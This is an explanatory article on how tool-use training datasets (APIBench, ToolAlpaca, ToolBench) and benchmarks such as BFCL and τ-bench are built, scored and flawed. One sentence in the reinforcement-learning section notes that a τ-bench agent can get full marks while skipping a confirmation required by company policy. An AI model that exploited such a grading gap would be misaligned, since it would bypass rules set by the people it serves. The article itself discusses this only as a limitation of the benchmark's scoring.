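# Training data for tool-using language models: how well it covers real APIs, several tools and several rounds

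## What is a tool-use training example, and what can it cover?

A large language model produces text, so it needs other software to look up today's exchange rate, book a flight or change a row in a database. Developers connect the two through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to request data or an action from another. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and a program around the model sends it and returns the result to the model as text. This is usually called tool use, tool calling or function calling.

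Language models learn much of their skill at using tools from examples that pair a user's request with the tool calls that fulfil it. Such examples are rarely available ready-made, so researchers create them, usually with the help of another language model. The best-known early collections include APIBench (built for a model named Gorilla) and ToolAlpaca. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) criticized these earlier datasets in *ToolLLM*, writing that they either left out real-world APIs or covered only a small and uniform set of them, and that their instructions never involved more than one tool. Papers define "tool", "API", "step" and "turn" differently, so this criticism has to be judged carefully.

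### How a model calls a tool

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes tool use as a loop. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, and the application, not the model, runs the matching code. The application then sends the output back to the model along with everything that came before. The model either answers the user or makes another call, and the loop can repeat as often as the task requires.

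What the model has to go on is the tool's documentation: a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema that lists its parameters. In simplified form, the documentation of a function that looks up public holidays might be:

```json
{
  "name": "getHolidays",
  "description": "List a country's public holidays in a given year.",
  "parameters": {
    "country": "string, required",
    "year": "integer, required"
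  }
}
```

A tool call is structured output that names a function and fills in its arguments, here `getHolidays` with `{"country": "Japan", "year": 2024}`. OpenAI says its system puts the documentation before the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. So a model learns the format itself from examples, aside from learning to use any particular tool well.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, is an open standard meant to replace the separate connections that developers had long written for each service. An MCP server is a program that can offer several tools. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the server answers a `tools/list` request with the names, descriptions and input schemas of its tools, and runs one of them when it receives `tools/call`.

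### One request, three training records

The holiday function comes from Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, where a public holiday tool groups three functions: `getHolidays`, `searchHolidays` and `getHolidayDetails`. A user asks for the list of holidays in Japan next year. Alongside the documentation, the record of the solution looks like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
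| Instruction | A request for the holidays in Japan next year |
| Thought | A note that the task needs the list for 2024 |
| Function | `getHolidays` |
| Input | `{"country": "Japan", "year": 2024}` |
| Tool response | Status code 200, then the list |
| Final response | The list, written out for the user |

A trajectory is the full record of a task, from the request through the reasoning, tool calls and responses to the final answer. This one has a single step, meaning one tool call and its response.

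In ToolAlpaca, a language model playing the tool wrote that response, including the status code, so it is a simulated response. An executed response comes from running real software, such as Nager.Date's *Public Holiday API*. This API accepts the request `GET /api/v3/PublicHolidays/2024/JP` and returns a list of holidays, each with a date, a local name, an English name and several other fields. It is a REST API, which means it follows representational state transfer, a common design for web services in which each resource has an address and programs act on it with standard web commands such as GET. The real service takes the two-letter code JP, while ToolAlpaca's function takes the word "Japan". A model has to learn which form to use from the documentation or an error message.

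Now suppose the user asks the model to find the date of Marine Day in Japan next year, explain what it celebrates, and add it to their calendar. The date changes from year to year, so the model calls `getHolidays`, which returns 15 July 2024 and an identifier for the holiday. The model passes the identifier to `getHolidayDetails` and gets a description. Then it calls `createEvent`, which belongs to a separate calendar tool, with the date from the first response. The request takes three steps and uses three functions from two tools. All of this happens in one turn, because a turn is one user message and everything the model does until it answers.

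Without the calendar, the record would still have two functions and two steps, but only one tool. A dataset could consist entirely of such records and include no examples of combining tools.

The second and third calls in this task also use values from the first response, so the model cannot write all three at the start. A request for the holidays of Japan and South Korea needs two calls, but neither depends on the other, so the model can issue them together (parallel calls). Both records have several steps, but only the one with dependent calls gives the model practice in reading a response before deciding what to do next.

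In the third version, the user replies to the answer, "I'll be away that Monday, move it to the Friday before." The model then calls `updateEvent` with the new date and the event's identifier, which the calendar returned in the previous turn. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends the same approach for a shopping cart. The protocol has no session linking one call to the next, so the server returns an identifier and the model has to include it in later calls.

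| Record | Tools | Functions | Steps | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the holidays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look up Marine Day and add it to the calendar | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, then move the event | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Papers mix up these columns. Some call a step a "round of execution". Tang and colleagues use "multi-turn" for the model's exchanges with the tool as well as with the user, and their records average 1.66 steps. Tool counts are more confusing. Qin and colleagues count every endpoint (each operation a service offers) as an API when they describe their own dataset, ToolBench, which gives 16,464 APIs in 3,451 tools. But their comparison table lists ToolAlpaca as having 400 tools and 400 APIs. ToolAlpaca has 426 tools with an average of 4.85 functions each, so counting it the same way would give roughly 2,000 APIs, about five times the number listed.

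### The dimensions of coverage

Coverage is how much of the range of real tools, tool combinations, steps, turns and starting data a dataset contains. Two of its dimensions concern realism, namely whether the documentation describes a real or an invented service, and whether the responses come from executing the calls or from simulation. A dataset can be realistic in one of these ways but not the other. Researchers can copy a real service's documentation and have a language model make up the responses, or they can invent an application, write its code and run it.

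A dataset can contain many tools without much variety, since five hundred weather services would add little to fifty. Even when a dataset has thousands of tools, each training example typically shows the model only a handful. OpenAI similarly suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

Individual records differ in the number of tools the task needs, the number of steps, the number of turns, and the starting data, meaning whatever the software already holds before the first call. The holiday service holds nothing about the user, but the calendar does. If there is already an appointment on 15 July, it may be best for the model to ask before adding another, and a record made with an empty calendar can't include that situation.

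Three tests are commonly used to evaluate trained models, and they emphasize different dimensions. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model picks the right function with the right arguments, abstains when no function fits, and handles tasks in which earlier calls change the state of the system. *LoopTool* (2025) reports that BFCL's third version has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn cases, so a model can score well overall but poorly on multi-turn cases. The fourth version adds web search and memory, according to the project's PyPI page.

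In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent follows a company's written rules while serving a customer played by a language model. The retail part starts from a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, and the airline part has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), adds a telecom setting where the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer in using them. Sierra's 2026 extension, *𝜏³-Bench*, adds voice calls and a bank's internal documents, and fixes faulty tasks in the older parts.

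AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, through 457 APIs. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's starting data fill 101 database tables with 370,000 rows on about 100 fictitious people. The agent works by writing code. *Position* (2026), which uses AppWorld for its experiments, reports an average of 1.8 apps and 9.5 APIs per task. If one app counts as one tool, a typical AppWorld task therefore has many functions and steps but few tools.

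A high count on one dimension is a poor guide to the others. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lists 28 tools for both τ-bench and an older test, ToolTalk, with 3.0 and 3.4 calls per task respectively. But conversations run to roughly 30 to 50 turns in τ-bench and 2 to 10 in ToolTalk. WildToolBench, with 618 tools, needs only 4.4 calls per task.

### What a model learns from the examples

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The model receives the documentation and the request about Japan, and training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded call more probable. Training reduces −Σ log p(xⱼ | everything before xⱼ), where x₁ to xₙ are the pieces of text in the recorded output. This sum is large when the model gave the recorded text a low probability. Tang and colleagues trained their model for three passes over their 3,938 records. The method depends heavily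 on what the records contain. If every recorded call succeeds, the training data contains no example of recovering from an error.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded solution. The model attempts the task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. τ-bench shows how such a program can work. Yao and colleagues give an attempt a score of 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent scores 1 if that return is the only change to the database and the messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still get full marks if it skips the confirmation required by company policy. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to similar conversations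 with users. This kind of training requires software that can run the same task repeatedly and a check that researchers can trust.

Either method can produce a model that can use only certain tools or one that can use tools in general, and the difference is hard to see until the model is given an unfamiliar tool. If the same few functions recur in every record, a model can do well in training by memorising their names and arguments, and using the documentation brings no further improvement. Memorising works less well when the records cover more tools. When Tang and colleagues raised the number of tools from 10 to 400 and kept the number of records fixed, accuracy on their validation set rose from 51 to 70 percent.

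The clearest historical example of the fixed kind is Toolformer, a model introduced by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023). It had five tools: a question-answering system, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. The researchers had a language model propose places in ordinary web text where a tool call might help. They ran each call and measured how well the model could then predict the words that followed. They kept a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ reached a set threshold, where L⁺ is the prediction loss with the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result. For example, in a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants, a calculator call that divides 400 by 1,400 returns 0.29, which makes the "29%" that comes next easy to predict. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls.

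Toolformer worked well within its five tools. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 40.4 with its tools and 14.8 with calls switched off. But Schick and colleagues had generated the calls independently of one another, so the training data contained no examples in which one tool's output became another's input. They also allowed at most one call per question in their tests. These limits affected questions whose answers change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. A sensible approach is to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to the question-answering system, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2 percent of these questions. It also did not read documentation at run time. Its knowledge of the five tools was stored in its parameters, so adding a sixth would have required generating new examples and fine-tuning again.

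## What did Gorilla's dataset teach a model to do?

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could choose among far more tools than Toolformer's five and read their documentation while answering. They built APIBench, a dataset of 1,645 APIs, and used it to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. They named the fine-tuned model Gorilla.

In this dataset, "API" means only a line of Python that loads a particular machine-learning model, such as an image classifier or a speech recogniser, from a public website. The models are real, but none of the calls books a flight or changes a calendar. Whether Qin and colleagues are right that APIBench lacks real-world APIs depends partly on whether loading a model counts as using one.

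### Building APIBench

Patil and colleagues started from model cards on three sites. A model card is a page where developers describe what a model does and how to load it. Torch Hub had only 94 models, so the researchers included all of them. The current version of TensorFlow Hub had 801, and they dropped those whose cards had little or no information. HuggingFace hosted 203,681 models, many of them badly documented, so they took the 20 most downloaded in each task category, such as translation or depth estimation, and reported a total of 925.

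The paper gives two counts for TensorFlow Hub, 696 and 626, but only 626 fits the stated total of 1,645 (94 + 626 + 925). The HuggingFace count of 925 is harder to explain, because 36 categories with at most 20 models each would give no more than 720. Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) reused this part of APIBench in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*, and their cleaned copy has as many as 40 models in one category, so the limit of 20 apparently did not hold everywhere.

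The researchers then converted each card to JSON, with ten fields that include the domain, the call itself, its arguments, example code and the model's measured performance. Shortened, the entry for a model that analyses street scenes looks like this:

```json
{
  "api_name": "HybridNets",
  "domain": "Object Detection",
  "api_call": "torch.hub.load('datvuthanh/hybridnets', 'hybridnets', pretrained=True)",
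  "performance": "92.8% recall on traffic objects"
}
```

The documentation still lacked user requests. The researchers wrote 18 examples by hand, six for each site, each pairing a request with an API. For every API, they gave GPT-4 the documentation and three of the six examples for that site, and asked it for realistic requests that the API could fulfil. They told it not to use or hint at the API's name, because a model could otherwise learn to copy the name from the request. Ten requests per API gave 16,450 pairs.

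Bell and colleagues found that in most HuggingFace records, the name field was not in the form the site uses to locate a model. They recovered the names from the calls where they could and discarded the rest.

### One message, one answer, one call

In one training record, a zoo wants to detect the movement of its animals:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| User message | The zoo's request, for one or two lines of Python that use TensorFlow Hub |
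| Domain | Image object detection |
| API call | `hub.load` with the web address of a detection model |
| Provider | TensorFlow Hub |
| Explanation | What the model does and what it returns |
| Code | A short program that loads the model and applies it to an image |

APIBench covers only the request and the call. Its records contain no tool response, simulated or executed, and Patil and colleagues note that they had not tested the example code. They built a system for running the calls, but it was not a focus of the paper.

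In a revised version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Patil and colleagues did run some of Gorilla's output. They checked 100 answers by hand. In 78 the model had called the right API, but only 72 of the programs ran. The other six failed because of errors in the code around the call. In one case Gorilla loaded the correct model for judging the sentiment of a comment, then passed a single number to a Python function that needs a list. Python reports this mistake in an error message, and a model with practice in reading such messages might fix it in the next step, but APIBench's examples have no next step.

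### Matching syntax trees

Patil and colleagues needed a way to score thousands of calls without running them. Running the calls would have helped little, because more than 40 of the available models can classify an image, and testing the output can't easily show whether the chosen model was appropriate.

They compared the structure of the code instead. A parser turns a line of code into an abstract syntax tree, with the function at the root and its arguments on the branches. Suppose the model writes:

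```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The scoring program looks for the function `torch.hub.load`, the repository `pytorch/vision` and the model `densenet121`. It ignores `pretrained=True`, which is optional. If the required parts match a subtree of an API in the database, the program identifies the call as a call to that API.

This also separates errors from hallucinations. If someone asks for speech recognition and the model returns the call above, that is an error, because `densenet121` exists but classifies images. If the call requests a made-up `densenet500` from the same repository, it matches nothing in the database and counts as a hallucination. The rates of accuracy, error and hallucination add up to 100 percent. A high error rate suggests that the model chooses poorly among real APIs, while a high hallucination rate suggests that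 it hasn't learned which APIs exist.

The scoring method depends on a complete database. Torch Hub was fully covered, but HuggingFace had hundreds of times more models than APIBench included, so a valid call could look like a hallucination. For HuggingFace, the researchers required Gorilla to match an API, while the other models only had to give the right domain. They were also lenient with HuggingFace's `pipeline` function, which picks a model if the caller doesn't name one. In the hand check of 100 answers, the tree matching and the human reviewer flagged the same calls as wrong, which is good evidence that the scoring works for Gorilla's own output.

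### Results without documentation

In the first set of tests the models saw only the user's request, a setting the paper calls zero-shot.

| Site | Gorilla, accuracy | GPT-4, accuracy | Gorilla, hallucination | GPT-4, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torch Hub | 59.13% | 38.70% | 6.98% | 36.55% |
| HuggingFace | 71.68% | 19.80% | 10.95% | 37.16% |
| TensorFlow Hub | 83.79% | 18.20% | 5.40% | 78.65% |

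The results in the table are for 2023 models, including the March version of GPT-4. They don't show how Gorilla would do against a current model, but they're still useful for working out what the training data contributed.

Much of what the dataset taught Gorilla was the names and addresses of APIs. On TensorFlow Hub, GPT-4 picked a wrong but existing API only 3.13 percent of the time, and nearly all its failures were calls to APIs that don't exist. Gorilla had seen the correct addresses in training. For the test set, the researchers held out 10 percent of the instruction-API pairs for HuggingFace and 20 percent for the other two sites. Since each API has about ten instructions, almost every API in the test also appears in the training data with a different request. *Chain-of-Rank* (2025), a later paper that uses the same data, also says the training and test sets share one pool of APIs.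 Gorilla could therefore do well by remembering which API goes with which kind of request.

When the researchers gave every model the correct documentation, Gorilla's advantage over GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, almost disappeared. Gorilla scored 67.20, 91.26 and 94.16 percent on the three sites (in the order of the table), and GPT-3.5 scored 66.31, 89.71 and 95.03 percent.

Some of the original gap also came from format. The 2024 version adds a test in which GPT-4 sees three worked examples before the request. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 18.20 to 77.37 percent on TensorFlow Hub, and it tied with Gorilla at 75.80 percent on Torch Hub. On HuggingFace it reached only 26.32 percent, against Gorilla's 58.05. The paper doesn't explain why these Gorilla scores for Torch Hub and HuggingFace differ from those in its main results (59.13 and 71.68), so the scores are best treated as rough.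 Torch Hub's test set is also small, at a fifth of roughly 940 pairs, so a gap of one or two points there amounts to only a few questions.

### Adding documentation to the request

A model that relies on memory goes out of date whenever an API changes. Patil and colleagues addressed this problem with retriever-aware training. A retriever searches a collection of documents for the one most relevant to a request. During training, each user message also contains an API's JSON entry, after the words "Use this API documentation for reference", and the model learns to produce the correct call from the request and the entry.

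They tried three retrievers at test time. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the request. GPT-Index compares numerical representations of meaning produced by an OpenAI model. The "oracle" always supplies the correct document, which no real retriever does, and so gives an upper limit. On HuggingFace, accuracy varied enormously:

| Documentation in the test request | Model trained without documentation | Model trained with documentation |
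|---|---|---|
| None | 71.68% | 0% |
| From BM25 | 11.28% | 17.04% |
| From GPT-Index | 28.10% | 47.46% |
| Correct document (oracle) | 45.58% | 91.26% |

A poor retriever greatly reduced accuracy. With BM25, the model trained without documentation fell from 71.68 to 11.28 percent. Even the correct document lowered its accuracy, presumably because its training had never included one. On TensorFlow Hub, BM25 similarly lowered accuracy from 83.79 to 34.30 percent, but the correct document lowered it by less than a point. On Torch Hub, GPT-Index made almost no difference.

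The table also shows that the name "Gorilla" covers two models. The one that produced the zero-shot results answers without being given any documentation. The other performs very well when given the right document, but scores zero on all three sites when given none.

This makes one claim in the 2024 version hard to accept. Patil and colleagues say there that retriever-aware training teaches the model to "judge" the retriever, because the document in a training record may be wrong while the recorded answer is right. A model trained on such records could learn to ignore bad documents and rely on what it remembers. But in the experiment they describe, the training documents came from the oracle and so were always correct. A model trained on those has no reason to learn anything except to copy the call from the document, and its scores of zero without a document and 17.04 percent with BM25 are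 what one would expect from copying. The two versions also give different advice, although the numbers in this table are essentially the same in both. The 2023 paper suggests that training without documentation may be better when no good retriever is available, while the 2024 paper concludes that training with effective retrieval is preferable.

Bell and colleagues come closer to testing the claim about judging documents. They trained a Llama 2 model on APIBench's HuggingFace records with documents from a real retriever, which ranked the right model first only 22.6 percent of the time. Their prompt warned that the document might be irrelevant. The trained model named the exact right model in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 25.7 percent for one trained without documents. These scores are much lower than Gorilla's, partly because only an exact match counts. In this single run, frequent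 exposure to wrong documents did not teach the model to benefit from retrieval.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gave the model one correct document and four irrelevant ones in each training record, but left the correct one out of some. It also had the model write out its reasoning with quotations from the document. On HuggingFace, RAFT scored 74.00 percent, compared with 61.06 for ordinary fine-tuning without retrieval and 42.59 with it. The written reasoning seems to have been essential, because RAFT scored 59.07 without it. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT matched ordinary fine-tuning without retrieval.

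### Where the design fits and where it stops

APIBench is well suited to teaching a model to choose among many APIs that do similar things. Its documentation has a performance field, so requests can include conditions, such as an image classifier with at least 80 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test. Torch Hub has one image classifier with 84.2 percent accuracy and another with 71.88, so a language model has to compare figures as well as descriptions. On such requests, Gorilla met the accuracy requirement 47.88 percent of the time without documentation, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did so 43.66 percent of the time. With the correct document, GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead of Gorilla, at 69.01 percent to 67.60.

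There is less evidence about how Gorilla handles changes in documentation. Patil and colleagues give the example of a request to remove the background from an image. Gorilla normally loads a model called `fcn_resnet50`, but switches to `fcn_resnet101` when the retrieved documentation lists that instead. The 2024 version adds that ResNet-101 had already appeared in Gorilla's training data as a component of other models. When the documentation listed a version with ResNet-60, which had not appeared there, Gorilla went back to `fcn_resnet50`. That is sensible if the documentation is wrong, but a failure if someone has just released such a model.

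Bell and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained a Gorilla-style model on APIBench and then updated only its collection of documents, adding models that HuggingFace had gained in later years. The trained model failed to return the new ones. Averaged over four successive collections, it picked the exact HuggingFace model 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for the retriever alone. Fine-tuning had apparently tied it to the names it learned in training, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to cope with change.

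APIBench doesn't teach other abilities at all. Its records contain no API responses, so a model can't learn from them to take a value from a response and use it, as the calendar task required with the date of Marine Day. They also contain no failed calls or retries with different arguments. And because Patil and colleagues considered only one API call per request, the dataset gives no practice in combining any of its 1,645 APIs. The zoo, for example, might well want one model to find the animals in a picture and a second to identify the species from the first model's output.

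## What did ToolAlpaca gain and lose by simulating its APIs?

To add real responses to records like APIBench's, someone has to find APIs that still run, sign up for access and test them. Tang and colleagues had language models simulate the responses instead. This let them include any service that had a name and a one-line introduction, even if nobody could call it any more.

Tang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a small model could learn to use tools that were not in its training data. GPT-4 could already do this from documentation alone, but researchers had mostly trained small models on a few specific tools, as with Toolformer. They fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chat model. They called both the dataset and the resulting models ToolAlpaca.

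### From a one-line introduction to a full specification

The researchers randomly picked 500 web services from public-apis, a GitHub list of more than 1,400 services in over 50 categories. The list supplied each service's name and a short introduction, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. It first expanded the introduction into a description of the tool's features, following a worked example about a pet adoption service. It then wrote a list of functions with their inputs and outputs, and finally turned that list into an OpenAPI specification, a standard format that gives the address, parameters and possible responses of every endpoint.

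One of the tools is Axolotl, whose whole introduction reads "Collection of axolotl pictures and facts". Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, print three requests for this tool with the correct calls:

| Request | Function | Input |
|---|---|---|
| A random picture of an axolotl | `getRandomAxolotlImage` | `{}` |
| Pictures of a medium-sized axolotl that is wild in colour | `searchAxolotlImages` | `{"color": "wild", "gender": "", "size": "medium", "page": 1}` |
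| Three facts about axolotls' habitats | `getAxolotlFacts` | `{"category": "habitat", "limit": 3}` |

The introduction doesn't mention colour, gender or size. ChatGPT may have known something about the real service from training, particularly if the service was well known, like Auth0, but the pipeline never compares the new documentation with the original.

Only the names and introductions of ToolAlpaca's APIs come from real APIs. A language model wrote the functions, parameters and responses, though Tang and colleagues describe the dataset as covering more than 400 "real-world tool APIs". *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), an independent check of two tool-use datasets, lists the source of ToolAlpaca's APIs as "synthesized w/GPT".

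The prompts also made the invented services tidier than many real ones. ToolAlpaca told ChatGPT to avoid functions that return excessive data and to keep the number of functions down. If a function needed an internal identifier, ChatGPT had to provide another function for finding it. This last rule is useful for training because it creates tasks in which the model has to look up the identifier first and then pass it to another function.

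The real holiday service, Nager.Date, is less convenient than ToolAlpaca's invented holiday tool. The invented tool has a function named `getHolidays`, while the corresponding function in the researchers' test of the real service is `PublicHolidayPublicHolidaysV3`. When the model called the real function for Australia's 2023 holidays, the response was too long to put into the conversation, so the model had to call a second function to search a saved file before it could answer.

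### Three roles for language models

ChatGPT played the user and wrote ten requests for each tool. Its instructions were to keep each request to one or two sentences, include concrete details, vary the phrasing, leave out the API's name, and favor requests that need several calls.

GPT-3.5 played the assistant, because it kept to the required output format more reliably than ChatGPT. At each step it wrote a thought, a function name and an input, then waited for the response. If the request lacked a required detail, the assistant could call a function named `getDetails` to ask the model playing the user for it. ToolAlpaca therefore includes some back-and-forth with the user, but only to fill in missing information. Each record ends with the assistant's answer, so the user never makes a new request.

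The third role, the tool executor, first checked the format and parameters of the call and converted the call into a web request. ChatGPT then used the request and the tool's OpenAPI specification to write a status code and a response. It had instructions to produce realistic data, suitable error messages and at least three items whenever the request set no limit. The assistant kept making calls until it judged it had enough information to answer.

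The executor's prompt contains the specification and the current request but none of the earlier calls, which is a problem for tasks with dependent steps. Suppose `searchHolidays` returns the identifier 17 for Marine Day, and the assistant passes 17 to `getHolidayDetails`. Nothing in the executor's prompt links 17 to Marine Day, so the executor has to make up a holiday and may well describe a different one. Similarly, if the assistant adds an event to a simulated calendar and then lists all events, the new one may be missing. These records can still teach a model to copy an identifier from one response into the next call, but they are poor training data for tasks where later responses must reflect earlier calls.

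### Several calls, usually to one tool

Tang and colleagues removed tools that might need non-text inputs or outputs and discarded tasks that took more than five steps. The remaining 426 tools fall into 50 categories. Of the 3,938 records, 2,512 have one function call and 1,426 (36 percent) have several. The overall average is 1.66 steps, but if the single-call records have one step each, the others average about 2.8.

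Iskander and colleagues describe the tasks as needing only one or two calls. The higher average may come from failed attempts and questions to the user, which are recorded as steps but aren't needed for the task.

Requests that need several calls seldom need several tools, because the model playing the user drafted each request from the documentation of only one tool. For example, it could write a request for the date and meaning of Marine Day, since the holiday tool has functions for both. Nothing in that documentation would lead it to include adding the date to a calendar, which would be a separate tool with its own ten requests.

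Some later users of the dataset don't train on records with more than one call. Fang and colleagues kept only the single-call examples, 2,513 for training and 62 for testing. They explain that later calls may depend on tool outputs the model hasn't seen.

ToolAlpaca's tools cover a wide range of subjects, including animals, jobs and news, but the selection depends on what developers happened to submit to a public list. *MCP-Zero* (2025), which presents a method for agents to find tools on MCP servers, rejects ToolAlpaca as test data on the ground that its scenarios don't match current uses.

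### Errors in the records

To check the quality of the dataset, one person reviewed 100 randomly chosen records:

| Question | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Can the tool fulfil the request? | 88% |
| Is the simulated response effective? | 92% |
| Are the calls and the final answer correct? | 80% |

The reviewer behind the 92 percent figure could judge whether a response was plausible and fitted the documentation, but not whether a real service would have returned it. ChatGPT had made up the functions, so in most cases there was no actual tool to compare with. Tang and colleagues nevertheless present the figure as a measure of how precisely the executor mimics actual tools.

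Iskander and colleagues used ChatGPT to check the whole training set against six criteria. Three cover whether the request gives enough detail, makes sense as a whole and can be solved with the tools. The other three cover whether the calls' parameters match the request, whether the calls cover everything the user asked for and whether any calls are unnecessary. The check flagged 12.7 percent of the requests as unsolvable, close to the 12 percent from the human review. It found parameter errors in 33.1 percent of records and at least one error of any kind in 44.8 percent.

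In one of their examples, the user wants a logo for a blog called "The Creative Mind", but the recorded call leaves the name empty. Training on that record teaches a model to ignore information the user has provided. The example may come from either of the two datasets they studied.

On 50 ToolAlpaca records that the researchers had annotated by hand, about a quarter of the automated check's flags were false alarms, and it missed a tenth of the faulty records. Correcting for both would lower the overall error rate to roughly 37 percent. That is still much higher than the rate implied by the human review, partly because the six criteria are stricter.

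Even so, ToolAlpaca did far better than ToolBench, the dataset that Qin and colleagues built from real APIs, where the same check flagged 84.0 percent of records. Iskander and colleagues suggest that this is because real documentation is often unclear, which leads the model writing the data to produce faulty requests and calls, and because ToolBench's tasks are more complicated. The comparison can't separate these two effects, but clear documentation was probably one benefit of simulating the APIs.

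### How close simulated responses come to real ones

Tang and colleagues did not compare their simulated responses with real ones. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with newer models in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. They collected real requests and responses from services on RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. They then gave GPT-4o the documentation and the request, much as ToolAlpaca's executor prompt does, and measured the cosine similarity between numerical representations of its response and the real one. GPT-4o scored 63.1 for calls that had succeeded and 36.0 for calls that had failed, on a scale where 100 means an exact match.

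A low score on successful calls isn't necessarily a problem for training data. No model can work out today's exchange rate from documentation, but a made-up rate is good enough for teaching a model to read a response and report it. The score on failed calls is more worrying. When a real service rejects a request because a parameter is missing or wrong, a model simulating that service from its documentation often returns a different kind of message. Guo and colleagues show that this can be improved by training a simulator on real responses, which scored 94.1 on failed calls.

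ToolAlpaca includes errors such as calls to functions that don't exist, malformed inputs and searches that find nothing. The executor's initial check probably produced many of these reliably, without needing ChatGPT to generate them. The check could not reproduce errors that arise from rules missing from the documentation, because ChatGPT also wrote the documentation.

Guo and colleagues ran three models on 158 tasks, both with real services and with GPT-4o simulating them. The models did considerably worse with the simulated services, so a simulated test can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

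### Results on unfamiliar simulated tools

Tang and colleagues built a test set of 100 tasks with 10 simulated tools that did not appear in training. In an earlier version of the paper, human graders judged that Vicuna-13B solved 32 percent of the tasks before fine-tuning and 80 percent afterwards, the same as GPT-3.5. The 7B model improved from 23 to 76 percent.

The researchers also counted the errors that the 13B model made before and after training:

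| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the program can't parse | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong function | 21 | 3 |
| Unnecessary call | 37 | 1 |
| Incorrect input | 15 | 9 |
| Made-up input | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong final answer | 35 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from following the format, choosing the right function and stopping at the right point. The inputs the model gave those functions improved much less, and it made up values slightly more often than before training. This fits the finding that about a third of the training records have parameter errors, although the untrained model may also have failed many tasks too early to make up a value.

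Vicuna ended up about as good as GPT-3.5 at calling tools, which is not very surprising because it was trained to reproduce GPT-3.5's calls. GPT-3.5 had played the assistant when the researchers created the training data. The test tools also came from the same pipeline as the training tools, with documentation in the same style. A high score therefore shows that the model can handle new subjects and functions when they are documented in a style it has already seen for hundreds of tools.

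Simulation also made it easy to test whether the variety of tools matters. The 19-point gain in accuracy from training on 400 tools instead of 10 can't come from having more data, because the number of records stayed the same. But the gain may not come entirely from the variety of tools. With only 10 tools, each has 40 times as many records, so many of the requests are bound to resemble one another, and more varied requests could improve accuracy by themselves. All the tools were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether 400 real APIs would have worked better.

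### Results on real APIs

The paper's main claim is that training on simulated tools also prepares a model for real ones. To test it, the researchers added 114 tasks with 11 real APIs. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4 graded both sets:

| Model | 10 simulated tools | 11 real APIs |
|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca-13B | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 72.8% |

The fine-tuned model could use real services to some extent. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B did poorly even with the simulated tools, so training on the simulated data probably accounts for most of its 61.4 percent score.

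But simulation may also have a drawback. ToolAlpaca-13B scored 8.6 points lower on real APIs than on simulated ones, while GPT-3.5 scored only 2.2 points lower. This would be expected if fine-tuning had fitted ToolAlpaca-13B to tidy, invented services. The evidence is weak, because with about 100 tasks, chance can shift each score by eight or nine points in either direction. On the real APIs, the gap between the two models is 13 tasks.

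The choice of services limits the claim more than the number of tasks does. Besides Nager.Date, the list has two services for airport and aviation data, the question-answering service WolframAlpha, and services that provide weather, dictionary entries, currency rates, facts about fruit, Chuck Norris jokes, useless facts and pictures of cats. Nearly all of the tasks involve looking something up. They don't test whether the model can safely change a booking or undo a mistake. In the examples that needed an access key, the user's message included it, so the model only had to copy it into the call.

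The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-4 graded each solution using the documentation, the request and a standard answer that listed the expected functions and parameters. It could accept retries after an error and had to judge whether the final response was reasonable. People checked the grades only for the simulated tools, so no one checked the grades behind the 61.4 percent.

Tang and colleagues present three of ToolAlpaca's solutions as successes with real APIs, but two are wrong. In one, a business owner asks for the current exchange rate from dollars to euros and the average rate for July. The model looks up the rate on 1 July, 0.917, and reports it as the average for the month.

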